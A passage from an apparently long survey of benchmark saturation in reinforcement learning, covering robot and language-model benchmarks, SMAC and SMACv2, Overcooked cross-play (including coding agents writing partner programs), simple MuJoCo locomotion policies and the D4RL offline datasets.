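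So there is some shared skill, but the accuracy of the predictions depends on the benchmarks. For RoboDojo, the scale reduced the error from 9.8 points to 3.9. For LIBERO it made little difference (6.4 points against 7.5), as expected when most policies score near the top. Predicting RoboTwin 2.0 scores from LIBERO alone gave an error of 12.9 points, worse than the 10.1 from guessing the average. The ceiling isn't the only possible reason, since LIBERO's robot has one arm and RoboTwin's has two.

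Some individual errors were large. The scale predicted that SmolVLA would score 92% on LIBERO, but it scored 67%. The prediction for OpenVLA-OFT, which its developers had trained specifically for LIBERO, was 58%, but it scored 97%.

### Language-model benchmarks

Akhtar and colleagues applied their saturation index to 60 benchmarks, mostly from developers' reports on new models and from widely cited papers. They rated 29 as highly or very highly saturated, 14 of them very highly. None of the 60 is a reinforcement learning suite, although a few, such as SWE-bench, require a model to act over several steps. The results may therefore not carry over to games or robots.

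The study also tested six ideas about what makes a benchmark saturate. It compared public with private test data, English with multilingual tests, human-written with machine-generated questions, multiple choice with free-form answers, old and popular benchmarks with newer ones, and varied questions with questions built from a template. The answer format and the use of templates made no clear difference. Multilingual tests looked less saturated, but they were 16 months younger on average. Tests written by experts seemed less saturated than others of similar age.

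When Akhtar and colleagues analysed all the factors together, a benchmark's age and its number of test items were the most consistently associated with saturation. The effect of age was modest. Of the benchmarks released in the previous two years, 43% were saturated, compared with 55% of those more than five years old, and the trend was not statistically significant. The effect of size comes partly from how the saturation index is calculated. If the top scores are 94% and 92%, cutting the test from 10,000 questions to 400 raises the index from 0.74 to 0.94.

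Most surprisingly, the private benchmarks were about as saturated as the public ones, even though keeping test data private should stop models from memorising the answers. However, only four of the 60 benchmarks were private. If you pick four of the 60 at random, there is about a 6% chance that none is saturated, so even if none of the private benchmarks had been saturated, the difference would have fallen just short of the usual 5% standard for statistical significance. The study gives little reason to rely on private test data alone, but it can't rule out a substantial benefit.

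In reinforcement learning, there is often nothing to keep private, because agents usually train on the test scenarios.

### Selective reporting and changing protocols

Surveys can only use the results that researchers choose to publish. Authors who select their StarCraft maps after seeing the results can leave out those where their method fails, which makes the benchmark look closer to solved than it is. Akhtar and colleagues note that many leaderboards omit recent models, and a missing model might break a tie at the top. Published StarCraft scores also often lack any indication of their reliability. Of the 75 papers in Gorsane and colleagues' survey, 26 gave no measure of spread and only one used a statistical test.

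The same algorithm can also get very different scores in different papers, as Gorsane and colleagues found for QMIX on MMM2. Game version and training length explained part of the variation, but scores still differed among papers that matched on both and on every other detail they reported.

A saturated map can look unsolved again in a later paper. *MAGIC* (2026) lists a final win rate on the corridor map of 48% for QMIX and 83% for its new method. A reader of that table alone would see clear progress and 17 points of headroom, but Hu and colleagues had reached 100% with tuned QMIX five years earlier. The 48% and 100% figures aren't strictly comparable, since the first is a final win rate over five training runs and the second is the best median from a version tuned for that map.

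Sometimes a test changes while its name stays the same. *Overcoming Environmental Meta-Stationarity in MARL via Adaptive Curriculum and Counterfactual Group Advantage* uses the old SMAC map names for SMACv2 versions with random starting positions, so a survey that matched results by map name would mix results from two tests.

Scores on robot benchmarks can also vary with the simulator version and with who runs the evaluation. When Yang and colleagues ran LIBERO on a newer version of its physics simulator, results on most tasks barely changed, but on one task the policy π0 went from 11 successes in 50 to 37. They also measured a 54% success rate for the policy GR00T N1.5 on SimplerEnv's WidowX tasks, while another team got 62% and NVIDIA, the policy's developer, reported 68%. Differences of this size can change when a benchmark appears to saturate.

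### Whether a saturated score reflects real skill

Akhtar and colleagues stress that saturation is a good sign if the benchmark is a valid test of a clearly defined skill. But published scores alone can't establish that a benchmark is valid. For example, on a StarCraft map with fixed starting positions, even an open-loop policy might win every battle without reacting to what happens.

Low scores can mislead too. Akhtar and colleagues cite OpenAI's finding that many of the SWE-bench Verified tasks that models often failed had checks that rejected correct solutions.

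RoboTwin 2.0 shows how much a score can depend on test conditions. Its clean and randomised versions contain the same 50 tasks. A policy that predated the benchmark was good enough to saturate the clean version, but the randomised version was not saturated for another 16 months.

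## Cooperative games: StarCraft and Overcooked

Published scores can show that a benchmark is saturated, but not whether it ever required the skill it was meant to test. Researchers have checked this in two cooperative games. In StarCraft battles, they hid the battlefield from the agents and found that many teams still won. In the cooking game Overcooked, they changed the starting situation or the partner and found failures that were not visible in the average score.

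### Near-perfect scores on SMAC

Samvelyan and colleagues built SMAC from 14 battle scenarios. A separate agent controls each unit in the learning team, and it can see up to a distance of nine and attack up to a distance of six. The enemy's built-in AI follows a fixed script. The agents win if they kill every enemy before time runs out. In some scenarios the two armies are equal, in others the enemy has extra units, and a few require a particular trick. On the map corridor, for example, six units have to block a narrow passage so that 24 enemies can't surround them. On 3s_vs_5z, three units have to lead five stronger ones around the map while shooting at them.

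To check that the maps weren't too easy, Samvelyan and colleagues tried a simple hand-written strategy in which the whole team attacks the nearest enemy until it dies, then moves on to the next. The strategy did fairly poorly, and they concluded that the maps required more complex behaviour. They hoped SMAC would remain a standard benchmark "for years to come".

Two years later, Yu, Velu and colleagues (2021), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative Multi-Agent Games*, tested MAPPO, a team version of the standard algorithm PPO. During training, a central component of MAPPO receives information from the whole battlefield and estimates how well the team is doing. MAPPO won at least 96.9% of battles on 18 of 23 maps, including all 14 scenarios, and between 84% and 94% on the other five. Each evaluation consisted of 32 battles, so 96.9% means one defeat.

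Yu and colleagues also tested independent PPO, which has no central component. Its win rate was within four points of MAPPO's on 22 of the 23 maps. On most of those maps, both methods won nearly every battle, so the scores couldn't have shown a benefit from the central component. But a ceiling effect explains only part of the similar results, because five maps left room for a difference and only one of them, 27m_vs_30m, showed a large one (94% for MAPPO against 70%).

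### Playing without observations

Ellis and colleagues tested whether agents needed to observe the battle by training two versions of the same algorithm on each map. The closed-loop version received the usual observations plus the time step. The open-loop version received only the time step and the agent's identity, so it could learn that agent 3 should move north at step 12, but not where the enemies were. They used MAPPO first, then QMIX on the maps that open-loop MAPPO had not completely solved.

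The table compares the results with the best win rates Hu and colleagues reached with tuned QMIX in 2021 and gives their difficulty labels.

| Map | Label | Tuned QMIX, 2021 | Open-loop policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2s3z | easy | 100% | as good as closed-loop |
| 1c3s5z | easy | 100% | as good as closed-loop |
| 3s5z | easy | 100% | as good as closed-loop |
| bane_vs_bane | hard | 100% | as good as closed-loop |
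| 2c_vs_64zg | hard | 100% | good with QMIX, learned nothing with MAPPO |
| 8m_vs_9m | hard | 100% | high win rate, but well below closed-loop |
| MMM2 | super hard | 100% | good with QMIX |
| 27m_vs_30m | super hard | 100% | high win rate, but well below closed-loop |
| 5m_vs_6m | hard | 90% | no good policy |
| 3s5z_vs_3s6z | super hard | 93% | no good policy |
| 6h_vs_8z | super hard | 93% | no good policy |
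| corridor | super hard | 100% | no good policy |

A map's difficulty label and win rate don't show whether agents must react to what they see. Tuned QMIX wins every battle on corridor and MMM2, both labelled "super hard". An open-loop policy, which ignores observations, does well on MMM2 but fails on corridor. So corridor has a ceiling effect for the best algorithms but still tests whether agents can use their observations.

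Closed-loop policies were significantly better overall. The open-loop policies had help during training, because the component that evaluated their actions had access to the central state, which describes the whole battlefield. The experiment therefore shows that a nearly fixed plan can win and that an algorithm can find one with this help, but an algorithm trained without the central state might not.

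The second kind of help continued after training. SMAC gives each agent a list of currently possible actions, which includes attacking an enemy only when that enemy is within range. A policy that attacks enemy 4 whenever possible and otherwise moves east will therefore start shooting once that enemy is in range, without any observations. Because the open-loop policies had access to this list, their success shows that many maps require very little information about the battle, but not that they require none.

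### Why a fixed battle needs no observation

In a fully deterministic battle, a team can win every time by repeating the actions from one victory, and each agent needs to know only its own identity and the current timestep. Any deterministic team policy, including the best one, can be replayed this way, so observations cannot raise the highest attainable score, though they may make a good plan easier to learn.

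SMAC battles contain some randomness, but on many maps there is too little to make a fixed plan fail. Such a plan can still be hard to discover. Good teams concentrate their fire on one enemy at a time without wasting shots on a target that is already dying, and an algorithm may need millions of training steps to learn this. Samvelyan and colleagues' hand-written strategy failed because its plan was too crude, so they could not tell from its failure whether a better plan would have to adapt to events.

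This also undermines SMAC as a test of teamwork under partial observability, where each agent sees only part of the situation. If agents can win by replaying recorded actions, they don't need to use what they see. Even in a random battle, hidden information tests teamwork only if one agent knows something that another needs and can't work out alone. SMAC's units start close together and see further than they can shoot, so teammates mostly see the same relevant enemies.

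### Predicting the value of a position from the clock

Ellis and colleagues looked for the same weakness in a different way. QMIX learns a value function, an estimate of how much reward the team can still expect if it takes a given set of actions. The researchers recorded thousands of battles played by trained QMIX teams, then trained a second network to reproduce the estimates. In the strictest version of the test, they set every observation and the entire central state to zero, so the second network could do little more than count steps.

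Its typical error was still only 5% to 10% of the average value for most of a battle, and about 15% at its peak. Masking did not cause all of that error, since a network given all the features also made mistakes. Masking all the features added at most 7 percentage points to the error on any map tested. The largest increase was on 5m_vs_6m, one of the four maps where open-loop policies failed.

This is weaker evidence than the win rates of the open-loop policies. A team that wins in much the same way each time also collects its reward at much the same pace, so elapsed time can predict how much reward is left. But two positions with the same value can require different actions, so predicting the value isn't enough to choose the right action.

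### SMACv2 and its random battles

Ellis and colleagues' replacement, SMACv2, changes three things. First, a program draws each unit's type at random before every battle. Each of StarCraft's three races has three possible types, so a team of five can have 21 different compositions. The probability of each type is fixed. *LLM-Guided Communication for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the Terran probabilities as 45% each for two kinds of soldier, the Marine and the Marauder, and 10% for the Medivac, which heals.

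Starting positions are also random. In some battles the two armies face each other in mirror image, and in others the enemy surrounds the agents from four directions. An agent in SMACv2 therefore doesn't know before a battle what type of unit it will be, where it will start or who its teammates will be. SMACv2 also gives units the sight and attack ranges of the original game, except that no attack range is below two, whereas all unit types in SMAC had the same ranges.

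There are 15 maps, five for each race. In each set of five, three maps have equal armies of 5, 10 or 20 units, and in the other two the agents are outnumbered, 10 against 11 or 20 against 23. Ellis and colleagues trained QMIX, QPLEX, MAPPO and independent PPO for 10 million steps, with three runs each. The algorithms won roughly half of the battles with equal armies but very few when outnumbered, particularly at 20 against 23, so the results on those maps are closer to a floor effect than a ceiling effect.

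An open-loop policy based on MAPPO failed on every SMACv2 map, including those where QMIX and MAPPO often won. This is better evidence that SMACv2 requires observation than the lower win rates, which stronger enemies would also have produced. Masking every feature added at least 12 percentage points to the error in predicting QMIX's value function, compared with at most 7 on the original SMAC maps.

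But MAPPO and independent PPO were still almost equal, as they had been on SMAC. A ceiling effect can't explain this, because win rates were far from 100%. The random battles require each agent to observe its surroundings, but learning from a view of the whole battlefield apparently helps the team little.

### Hiding enemies from teammates

Ellis and colleagues added a variant, the Extended Partial Observability challenge, to test whether agents can cope with information that only a teammate has. The first agent to spot an enemy can always see it when it is in range. For each of the other agents, a single random draw decides, with probability p, whether it can see that enemy for the rest of the battle. At the recommended setting of p = 0, only the first agent ever sees the enemy. The agents have no direct communication channel, so they have to communicate through their movements and choice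 of targets.

The variant also removes the list of possible actions. With the list in place, hiding enemies made little difference, probably because agents could keep trying to attack an enemy they couldn't see and use the list to learn when it was in range. This makes it more likely that the list helped the open-loop policies on the old maps.

The agents have six units against five because in even battles they struggled too much with the basics for the hidden information to have a large effect. When all agents could see every enemy in range (p = 1), QMIX and MAPPO won nearly every battle in several cases. When only the first agent to spot an enemy could see it (p = 0), they struggled to reach even modest win rates. Giving the other agents a 50% chance of seeing each enemy hardly helped.

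Since the armies are the same at both settings, the comparison isolates the effect of hiding information on the win rate. It doesn't show how much of the drop better teamwork could recover. Movements can convey only limited information during a battle, so the best attainable win rate at p = 0 may be well below the win rate at p = 1.

### SMACv2 scores in 2026

SMACv2 still has headroom, judging by the results published in 2026. *MAGIC* tested six methods on five old maps and one SMACv2 map. For the SMACv2 map, with five-against-five Protoss battles, it reports win rates of 66.5% for its new method, 47.5% for MAPPO and 36.8% for QMIX. The six methods' win rates span 30 percentage points on this map, but only 8.5 on the old map 3s5z, where all of them win at least 89% of the time.

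QMIX's 36.8% win rate is lower than the roughly even rates that Ellis and colleagues reported for battles with equal armies. The experiments may differ in training length or settings, so the 30-point lead over QMIX could partly reflect a weak version of it.

*MASTARS* (2026) used QMIX to record battles that other agents could learn from. It reports that the recordings' win rates do not approach 100%, and attributes this to SMACv2's randomness and difficulty. Its medium-quality recordings of three-against-three battles have win rates of 42% for Protoss and 43% for Zerg.

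A method that does well on the old maps may not do well on the new ones. *Multi-Agent Decision-Focused Learning via Value-Aware Sequential Communication* (2026) reports such a difference as a limitation of its method, although its SMACv2 runs were also much shorter than those of the algorithms it was compared with. In *Breakthrough the Suboptimal Stable Point in Value-Factorization-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a new method earned slightly more reward than QMIX on SMACv2 but won about as often. The paper argues that reward is the better measure because agents learn to maximise it. But agents earn reward for damaging enemies as well as for winning, so a team can increase its reward and still lose the battle.

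As with the old benchmark, researchers report results on only some of the maps. *LLM-Guided Communication for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* and *Retaining Suboptimal Actions to Follow Shifting Optima in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) both use only the three maps with five units on each side. Their results therefore provide little evidence about performance in the outnumbered battles, where the early scores were lowest.

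### Unit tests in Overcooked

All StarCraft agents in these experiments fight beside the teammates they trained with, but a robot or program that works with people has to cope with partners it has never met. Researchers often study this problem in Overcooked, a simplified version of a video game in which two cooks share a kitchen. The cooks put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, put it in a dish and serve it. Both receive 20 points for each soup served.

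*Evaluating the Robustness of Collaborative Agents* (Knott, Carroll and colleagues, 2021) borrows the idea of unit tests from software engineering, where programmers check a program on specific inputs that might break it. It presents ten kinds of situation in which the right response is obvious to a person. Some put the agent in an unusual kitchen, for example with the wrong object in its hands or many objects on the counters. Others give it an awkward partner, who might need the agent to step out of the way. In two of the tests the partner stands still or acts at random, and the agent has to notice this over time and take over the partner's work.

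They varied the starting positions in each test and used four kitchen layouts. An agent's score was its success rate over 50 attempts at each test. For comparison, they measured the usual average reward with 20 partners the agent had not trained with. Ten were networks that imitated recorded human play, and the other ten were planning programs with human-like habits, such as pausing to think.

None of the trained agents scored above 65% on the unit tests. A planning program at its highest ability setting scored 86% on the tests with unusual kitchens and 95% on those with awkward partners, so the tests were not unreasonably hard.

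The tests and the average reward often led to different conclusions. One training method started episodes from situations in recorded human games instead of always using the standard start. The method raised test scores in nearly every comparison, but the average reward stayed the same or fell. Someone who looked only at reward would have rejected a method that made agents more robust.

The difference is even clearer among the models of human players. Averaged over the four layouts, the best imitation networks earned a reward of 71.8, and planning programs fitted to human play earned 77.7, less than a third of a soup more. But the imitation networks passed 21% of the tests with unusual kitchens and the planning programs passed 81%.

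Average reward can also favour agents whose training resembles the evaluation. Agents trained with a mixture of ten imitation networks and ten planning programs earned more reward than agents trained with 20 imitation networks, but the partners used to measure reward were the same kind of mixture. The two groups of agents did about equally well on the unit tests, and the whole gain in reward came from one layout, a kitchen with a narrow corridor.

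Hand-written tests also have weaknesses. The planning program had almost no memory, but it passed 75% of the tests meant to require it, a higher rate than the trained agents, which did have memory. Passing those tests is therefore poor evidence that an agent remembers what its partner has done. Knott and colleagues also left out situations with several reasonable responses, and designed some tests after watching where trained agents went wrong. The pass rates are useful for finding weaknesses, but they don't estimate how often an agent would fail in ordinary play.

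### Partners who trained apart

Knott and colleagues showed that agents struggle in unfamiliar situations. In *OvercookedV2*, Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) asked how much of agents' trouble with new partners comes from this, and how much comes from incompatible ways of working together. They compared self-play, where agents play with the partner they trained with, and cross-play, where they play with an agent from a separate training run. If agents trained by the same method can't work together, they are unlikely to work well with people.

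A small guessing game shows why the two causes are easy to confuse. Alice sees a cat or a dog and presses one of several buttons. Each button lights one of two bulbs, depending on the animal. Odd-numbered bulbs mean one animal and even-numbered bulbs the other, whichever button Alice presses. Bob sees the bulb and guesses the animal. They don't need to agree on a convention, because Bob can always work out the animal from the bulb's number. Yet Bobs trained in self-play failed with new partners, because they had learned only the bulbs that their own Alice used. A Bob trained with an Alice who pressed buttons at random guessed perfectly with every partner.

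To test this explanation in Overcooked, Gessler and colleagues trained ten agents by ordinary self-play on each of five popular layouts. They also trained ten agents whose episodes began in a wider range of situations. Ten times during training, they let every pair of these agents play together and saved every tenth state as a starting point. The agents still learned only in self-play, so they had no chance to develop habits with each other. The table gives the average scores.

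| Layout | Ordinary training: own partner | Ordinary training: new partner | Varied starts: own partner | Varied starts: new partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 259 | 257 | 259 | 255 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 | 278 | 277 | 276 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 269 | 198 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 200 | 193 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 184 | 140 |

When agents trained from varied starting states, their score with new partners roughly doubled on two layouts and nearly reached the self-play score on a third. Gessler and colleagues concluded that most failures occurred because the agents had practised in too few situations (poor state coverage). They therefore considered the old Overcooked unsuitable for testing coordination with new partners.

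The results support this conclusion better for some layouts than for others. Varied starts reduced the gap between scores with own and new partners from 61 points to 8 in Forced Coordination, but only from 118 to 71 in Coordination Ring. Part of the remaining gap is there only because the self-play score also rose. The new starting points came from games among the same ten agents that later met in cross-play, so each agent had practised in situations its future partners tended to create. The gap might have been larger with partners from outside this group.

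In the two easiest layouts, ordinary agents were already as good with new partners as with their own. But when Gessler and colleagues played with agents from an online demonstration, some agents stopped making progress after the human put plates on several counters, even in Cramped Room. These agents stood in a corner, or kept picking up an onion and putting it down again. Cross-play between similar agents can miss such failures because neither partner does anything unusual.

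### OvercookedV2

In the original Overcooked benchmark, both cooks can see everything, so neither has information the other needs. OvercookedV2 limits how far the cooks can see and adds several ingredients and recipes. The game picks a recipe at random, and only a cook near a sign can see it. The cooks can lose points for serving the wrong dish.

Gessler and colleagues designed three kinds of problem, each in a simpler and a more complex layout:

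- In Grounded Coordination, one cook sees the recipe and the other prepares the dish. The first cook can pay a small penalty to press a button that shows the recipe to the second.
- In Test-Time Protocol Formation, there is no such button. The cooks have to work out a signal during the game, using the information that a delivery was correct.
- In Demo Cook, one cook has to recognise the recipe from the ingredients that the other puts in the pot.

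All four training methods tested produced agents that did badly with new partners. Ordinary self-play agents scored 145 to 195 points with their own partners but between −81 and 40 with new ones. They had developed private signals, such as leaving an ingredient on a particular counter, and a partner who didn't know the signal kept delivering the wrong dish or stopped working.

Varied starts helped much less on these layouts, which suggests that most of them test more than state coverage. The exception was the simpler Demo Cook layout, where varied starts raised the score with new partners from 36 to 112. Gessler and colleagues expected the layouts that require adaptation during play to need fundamentally new methods.

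### Coding agents as partners

*Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (Chirra, Nakahashi et al., November 2026) reported high scores on all six layouts for programs written by ordinary coding agents, which are language models with tools for writing and running code. Each agent had two hours to write a program that would play the game. It was given the rules and told to score as highly as possible with unknown partners, but it could practise only with copies of its own program. It had no access to the internet or the game's source code. The finished program played without help from the language model.

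Chirra and colleagues ran each language model six times, with differently worded instructions, and paired programs from separate runs. The table shows average scores. The "best earlier method" is the best of Gessler and colleagues' four methods and two others that Chirra and colleagues tested.

| Layout | Self-play agents, own partner | Self-play agents, new partner | Best earlier method, new partner | GPT-6 Astra, new partner | Claude Fable 5.1, new partner |
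|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demo Cook Simple | 172 | 36 | 112 | 191 | 196 |
| Demo Cook Wide | 195 | 40 | 62 | 211 | 203 |
| Grounded Coordination Simple | 154 | −55 | 46 | 137 | 134 |
| Grounded Coordination Ring | 164 | −12 | 83 | 150 | 130 |
| Test-Time Simple | 145 | −81 | 7 | 155 | 172 |
| Test-Time Wide | 194 | −30 | 23 | 177 | 218 |

The improvement is largest in the test-time layouts, which had seemed to need new methods. Some of the programs track how a partner responds to a signal and switch to another signal if the first doesn't work. Programs written by different models also scored higher together than agents from separate training runs of the best earlier method. Weaker models did much worse. GPT-5.6 Luna, for example, scored only 8 and 4 on the two test-time layouts with new partners.

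Separate runs of one language model are less independent than separate runs of a reinforcement learning algorithm trained from scratch, because they share everything the model learned from its training text, perhaps including descriptions of OvercookedV2. When Chirra and colleagues asked models about the benchmark, the Claude models could name all six layouts and GPT-6 Astra couldn't name any, but no model could draw a layout exactly.

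They also designed two new layouts. GPT-6 Astra scored 66 and 77 on these with new partners, while self-play agents scored 31 and 36, down from 90 and 80 with their own partners. Memorised solutions therefore can't explain the whole advantage. The models may still share general ideas about which signals are sensible, as people do when they work with strangers.

The instruction to prepare for strangers also mattered. When Chirra and colleagues instead told the models to maximise their score with their own copies, the more capable models scored higher in self-play but had a larger gap between their self-play and cross-play scores. A strong model can evidently produce a flexible partner or one that depends on private signals, and a self-play score doesn't show which.

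It is unclear how much headroom OvercookedV2 still has. In Grounded Coordination Simple, Claude Fable 5.1 scores 134 with both its own copies and new partners. Self-play agents reach 154 with their own partners, partly because private signals let them avoid the penalty for using the button. New partners share no private signals, so the best attainable score with them may be below 154. But in Test-Time Wide, the four strongest models range from 120 to 218, so that layout can still separate them.

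Cross-play can also have a ceiling effect, as Chirra and colleagues' results in the card game Hanabi show. Players see everyone's cards except their own, give each other a limited number of hints and can score at most 25 points together. One reinforcement learning method, which encourages agents to vary their actions during training, averaged 24.4 with partners from separate runs of the same method. Its average dropped to 4.4 with a bot that follows conventions popular among human players. Claude Fable 5.1's programs scored 19.5 with partners from separate runs and 14.9 with the bot. After the model received a written description of the conventions, its programs scored 20.3 with the bot.

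## Simulated locomotion and offline datasets

Agents can win many StarCraft battles with almost no observations because the battles hardly vary. On the most widely used walking benchmark, very simple policies did about as well as many neural networks. One of these simple policies observed nothing, even though a body that ignores its own balance would be expected to fall over. On benchmarks where agents learn from recorded data, some agents did well even after researchers had replaced the rewards with zeros or random numbers.

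### Walking with a linear policy

In the MuJoCo locomotion tasks, a simulated body has to move forward as fast as possible. The bodies include a one-legged Hopper, a two-legged Walker2d, a four-legged Ant and a Humanoid. At each step, Hopper's reward is its forward speed, plus 1 if it hasn't fallen, minus a small penalty for effort. The reward for speed has no cap, so scores can't bunch at a fixed maximum as win rates do. But a high score can still take less skill than the task seems to require.

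In *Towards Generalization and Simplicity in Continuous Control* (2017), Rajeswaran, Lowrey and colleagues looked for the simplest policies that could do these tasks. Their linear policy sets each motor's torque to a weighted sum of the observations, such as joint angles, with fixed weights. Their RBF policy first passes random mixtures of the observations through sine functions, so it can represent slightly more complicated rules. They compared both with published scores for neural networks trained by TRPO, a predecessor of PPO.

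| Task | Linear policy | RBF policy | Neural network (TRPO) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 366 | 365 | 131 |
| Hopper | 3,651 | 3,810 | 3,668 |
| HalfCheetah | 4,149 | 6,620 | 4,800 |
| Walker2d | 5,234 | 5,867 | 5,594 |
| Ant | 4,607 | 4,816 | 5,007 |
| Humanoid | 6,440 | 6,849 | 6,482 |

The RBF policy scored higher than the network in five of the six tasks when tested without the random noise it adds to its actions during training. With the noise, it scored higher in only three, so the results suggest rough parity.

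Rajeswaran and colleagues partly blamed the design of the tasks. Every episode starts with the body upright and close to its normal gait, and in most tasks it ends when the body falls. A policy therefore needs to work only in a narrow range of situations. When they gave the trained walker a small push, it fell and couldn't get up. The swimmer couldn't turn back after they changed its heading.

They then built harder versions in which some episodes began with the body on the ground or facing the wrong way, and a fall no longer ended the episode. On the harder walker task, an RBF policy with 500 sine features scored best, followed by a neural network. The linear policy learned to get up but walked less efficiently. Policies trained from varied starts also withstood pushes better, although their training included no pushes. The harder tasks exposed a weakness of linear policies but gave no reason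 to prefer a multi-layer network.

### Random search

*Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning* (Mania, Guy and Recht, 2018) also simplified the training. Its method, augmented random search (ARS), starts with a linear policy whose weights are all zero. In each round, it generates many small random changes to the weights, runs one episode with each change added and one with it subtracted, and moves the weights towards the changes that earned more reward.

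The table compares ARS with PPO and soft actor-critic (SAC), one of the strongest deep methods of the time. Mania and colleagues read the deep methods' scores from published graphs, so those scores are approximate.

| Task | Training steps | ARS | Deep method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 1 million | 361 | PPO, 110 |
| Hopper | 1 million | 3,047 | PPO, 2,300 |
| HalfCheetah | 1 million | 2,345 | PPO, 1,900 |
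| Walker2d | 1 million | 894 | PPO, 3,500 |
| Hopper | 2 million | 3,306 | SAC, 3,000 |
| Walker2d | 5 million | 4,205 | SAC, 3,500 |
| HalfCheetah | 10 million | 5,024 | SAC, 11,500 |
| Ant | 10 million | 2,072 | SAC, 2,500 |

ARS was ahead in five of the eight comparisons. But SAC scored more than twice as much as ARS on HalfCheetah, so that task could still distinguish between strong methods.

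ARS was also less reliable than it appears from the table. Mania and colleagues had tuned it on the same three random seeds that produced these scores. When they trained it with 100 new seeds, it succeeded about 70% of the time on most tasks but only 20% on Walker2d.

They also found a problem with the Humanoid's scoring. The body earns 5 points for every step on which it hasn't fallen, and an episode lasts up to 1,000 steps, so standing still earns almost 5,000 points. Earlier studies had used 2,500 or 5,280 points as the threshold for success. The Humanoid scores in the first table, from 6,440 to 6,849, look almost equal partly because most of the points can come from not falling.

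ARS found linear policies that scored more than 11,500 on the Humanoid, the highest published result at the time. With some seeds, however, the Humanoid learned to hop on one leg, walk backwards or move in a swirl. The reward depends only on speed, effort and staying upright, so a good score doesn't guarantee a normal walk.

### Walking by the clock

Linear policies still observe the body. Raffin, Sigaud and colleagues (2023), in *An Open-Loop Baseline for Reinforcement Learning Locomotion Tasks*, removed the observations too. Their policy moves each joint back and forth in a fixed rhythm:

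desired position of joint i at time t = aᵢ × sin(θᵢ(t) + φᵢ) + bᵢ

Here aᵢ is how far the joint swings, bᵢ is the centre of the swing, and φᵢ sets its timing relative to the other joints. The phase θᵢ(t) advances at one speed while the sine is positive and at another while it is not, so a leg can, for instance, swing forward quickly and push back slowly. All joints share these two speeds, so the policy has only about a dozen adjustable numbers. A search program tries different values and compares the total reward of each episode.

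This policy is open-loop, but a standard feedback controller compares each joint's actual position with the desired one and sets the torque accordingly. The policy receives no information about the body's height, speed or balance, so it can't take a different step when the body begins to tip over.

Raffin and colleagues tested the oscillators on five MuJoCo tasks, with ten training runs of a million steps for each method. The oscillators performed about as well as PPO and better than ARS and DDPG, an older deep reinforcement learning method. SAC outperformed the oscillators on most tasks, but not on Swimmer. Training on HalfCheetah took two minutes for the oscillators on an ordinary processor, while SAC took 80 minutes, or 30 with a graphics card.

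Raffin and colleagues built in the knowledge that walking is rhythmic, while PPO had to discover it, so the methods are not equally general. Still, the experiment shows that a policy can match PPO on these tasks without reacting to what the body is doing. SAC's higher scores require more than this simple rhythm. They could come from using the observations or just from a better-shaped movement, and testing an open-loop policy with more parameters would help to tell which.

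### Sensor noise and a real robot

To test robustness, Raffin and colleagues added noise to one sensor reading, or replaced it with zero or a large constant. SAC's performance fell rapidly. PPO and ARS also got worse, but less so. The oscillators were unaffected because they don't use the sensor, but random pushes, about 50 per episode, did reduce their performance.

Training can partly fix SAC's weakness. When Raffin and colleagues trained SAC with noise on the same sensor, it learned to ignore that reading and performed much better under the noise. The sensor was therefore not needed for a good score, even though SAC trained without the noise depended on it. The researchers knew about this fault in advance, and they didn't test whether the training also protects against faults in other sensors.

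They then trained SAC and the oscillators in a simulation of a cat-sized, four-legged robot with springs in its joints, and ran the resulting policies on the real robot.

| Policy | Speed in simulation | Speed on the real robot |
|---|---|---|
| SAC | 0.81 m/s | 0.04 m/s |
| Oscillators | 0.55 m/s | 0.36 m/s |

SAC was almost 50% faster in simulation, but the oscillators were nine times as fast on the real robot. SAC had learned rapid, jerky commands that worked in the simulator, which didn't model the motors' dynamics. The oscillators' movements are smooth by design.

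Engineers usually vary the simulator's physics during training or penalise jerky movements to avoid this kind of failure. Raffin and colleagues deliberately did neither, so the result isn't a fair estimate of how well reinforcement learning can control real robots. But it shows that a policy's lead in simulation can disappear on a real robot when training omits these precautions.

### D4RL and learning from recordings

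In offline reinforcement learning, an agent learns from a fixed dataset of recorded actions and their results, without trying any actions itself during training. This is useful where trial and error would be dangerous, as in medicine.

*D4RL* (Fu, Nachum and colleagues, 2020) became the most popular benchmark for offline reinforcement learning. Earlier datasets were mostly recordings of partly trained agents, and a 2019 study found that they couldn't separate new algorithms from simple baselines. D4RL keeps some data of this kind but adds human demonstrations, data from hand-written controllers, and recordings made for other purposes. Its 42 datasets cover walking, mazes, robot hands, a kitchen and traffic. A score of 0 corresponds to random actions, and 100 usually to an expert.

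Some of the new tasks test stitching, or combining parts of different recordings. If one recording goes from A to B and another from B to C, the agent should be able to go from A to C. In AntMaze, a four-legged robot must do this to cross a maze, and it gets a reward only when it reaches the goal. The best algorithm at release scored about 15 in the two large mazes, and most scored zero. To check that these mazes were solvable, Fu and colleagues confirmed that the recordings covered every corridor several times.

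Four years later, *D5RL* (Rafailov, Hatch and colleagues, 2024) called D4RL increasingly saturated. The paper noted that D4RL's walking tasks still relied largely on data from agents in training, and that its mazes were limited in difficulty and variety.

Scores on the walking tasks only partly support this. The table compares the best score at release with the best score from five algorithms that Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) later tested in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*. "Medium" data come from a partly trained agent, and "medium-replay" data include everything the agent did during training.

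| Dataset | Best score, 2020 | Best score, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper, medium | 58 | 95 |
| Hopper, medium-replay | 49 | 102 |
| Walker2d, medium | 81 | 88 |
| Walker2d, medium-replay | 27 | 86 |
| HalfCheetah, medium | 46 | 57 |
| HalfCheetah, medium-replay | 48 | 49 |

The comparison is rough because Li and colleagues used a later version of the datasets, which can change scores a lot. On a mixture of mediocre and expert Hopper data, imitating the recordings scored 112 in the 2020 tests but 54 in Li and colleagues' tests.

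HalfCheetah still seems to have about 50 points of headroom on the medium-replay data. But it may be impossible to learn expert running from a mediocre policy's data, so the real headroom could be much smaller.

### Good scores from wrong rewards

An offline dataset lists what the agent observed, what it did, what reward it got and what happened next. Li and colleagues kept everything except the rewards, which they replaced with zeros, random numbers between 0 and 1, or the true rewards multiplied by −1. They then trained about 16,000 agents and measured their performance by the true reward.

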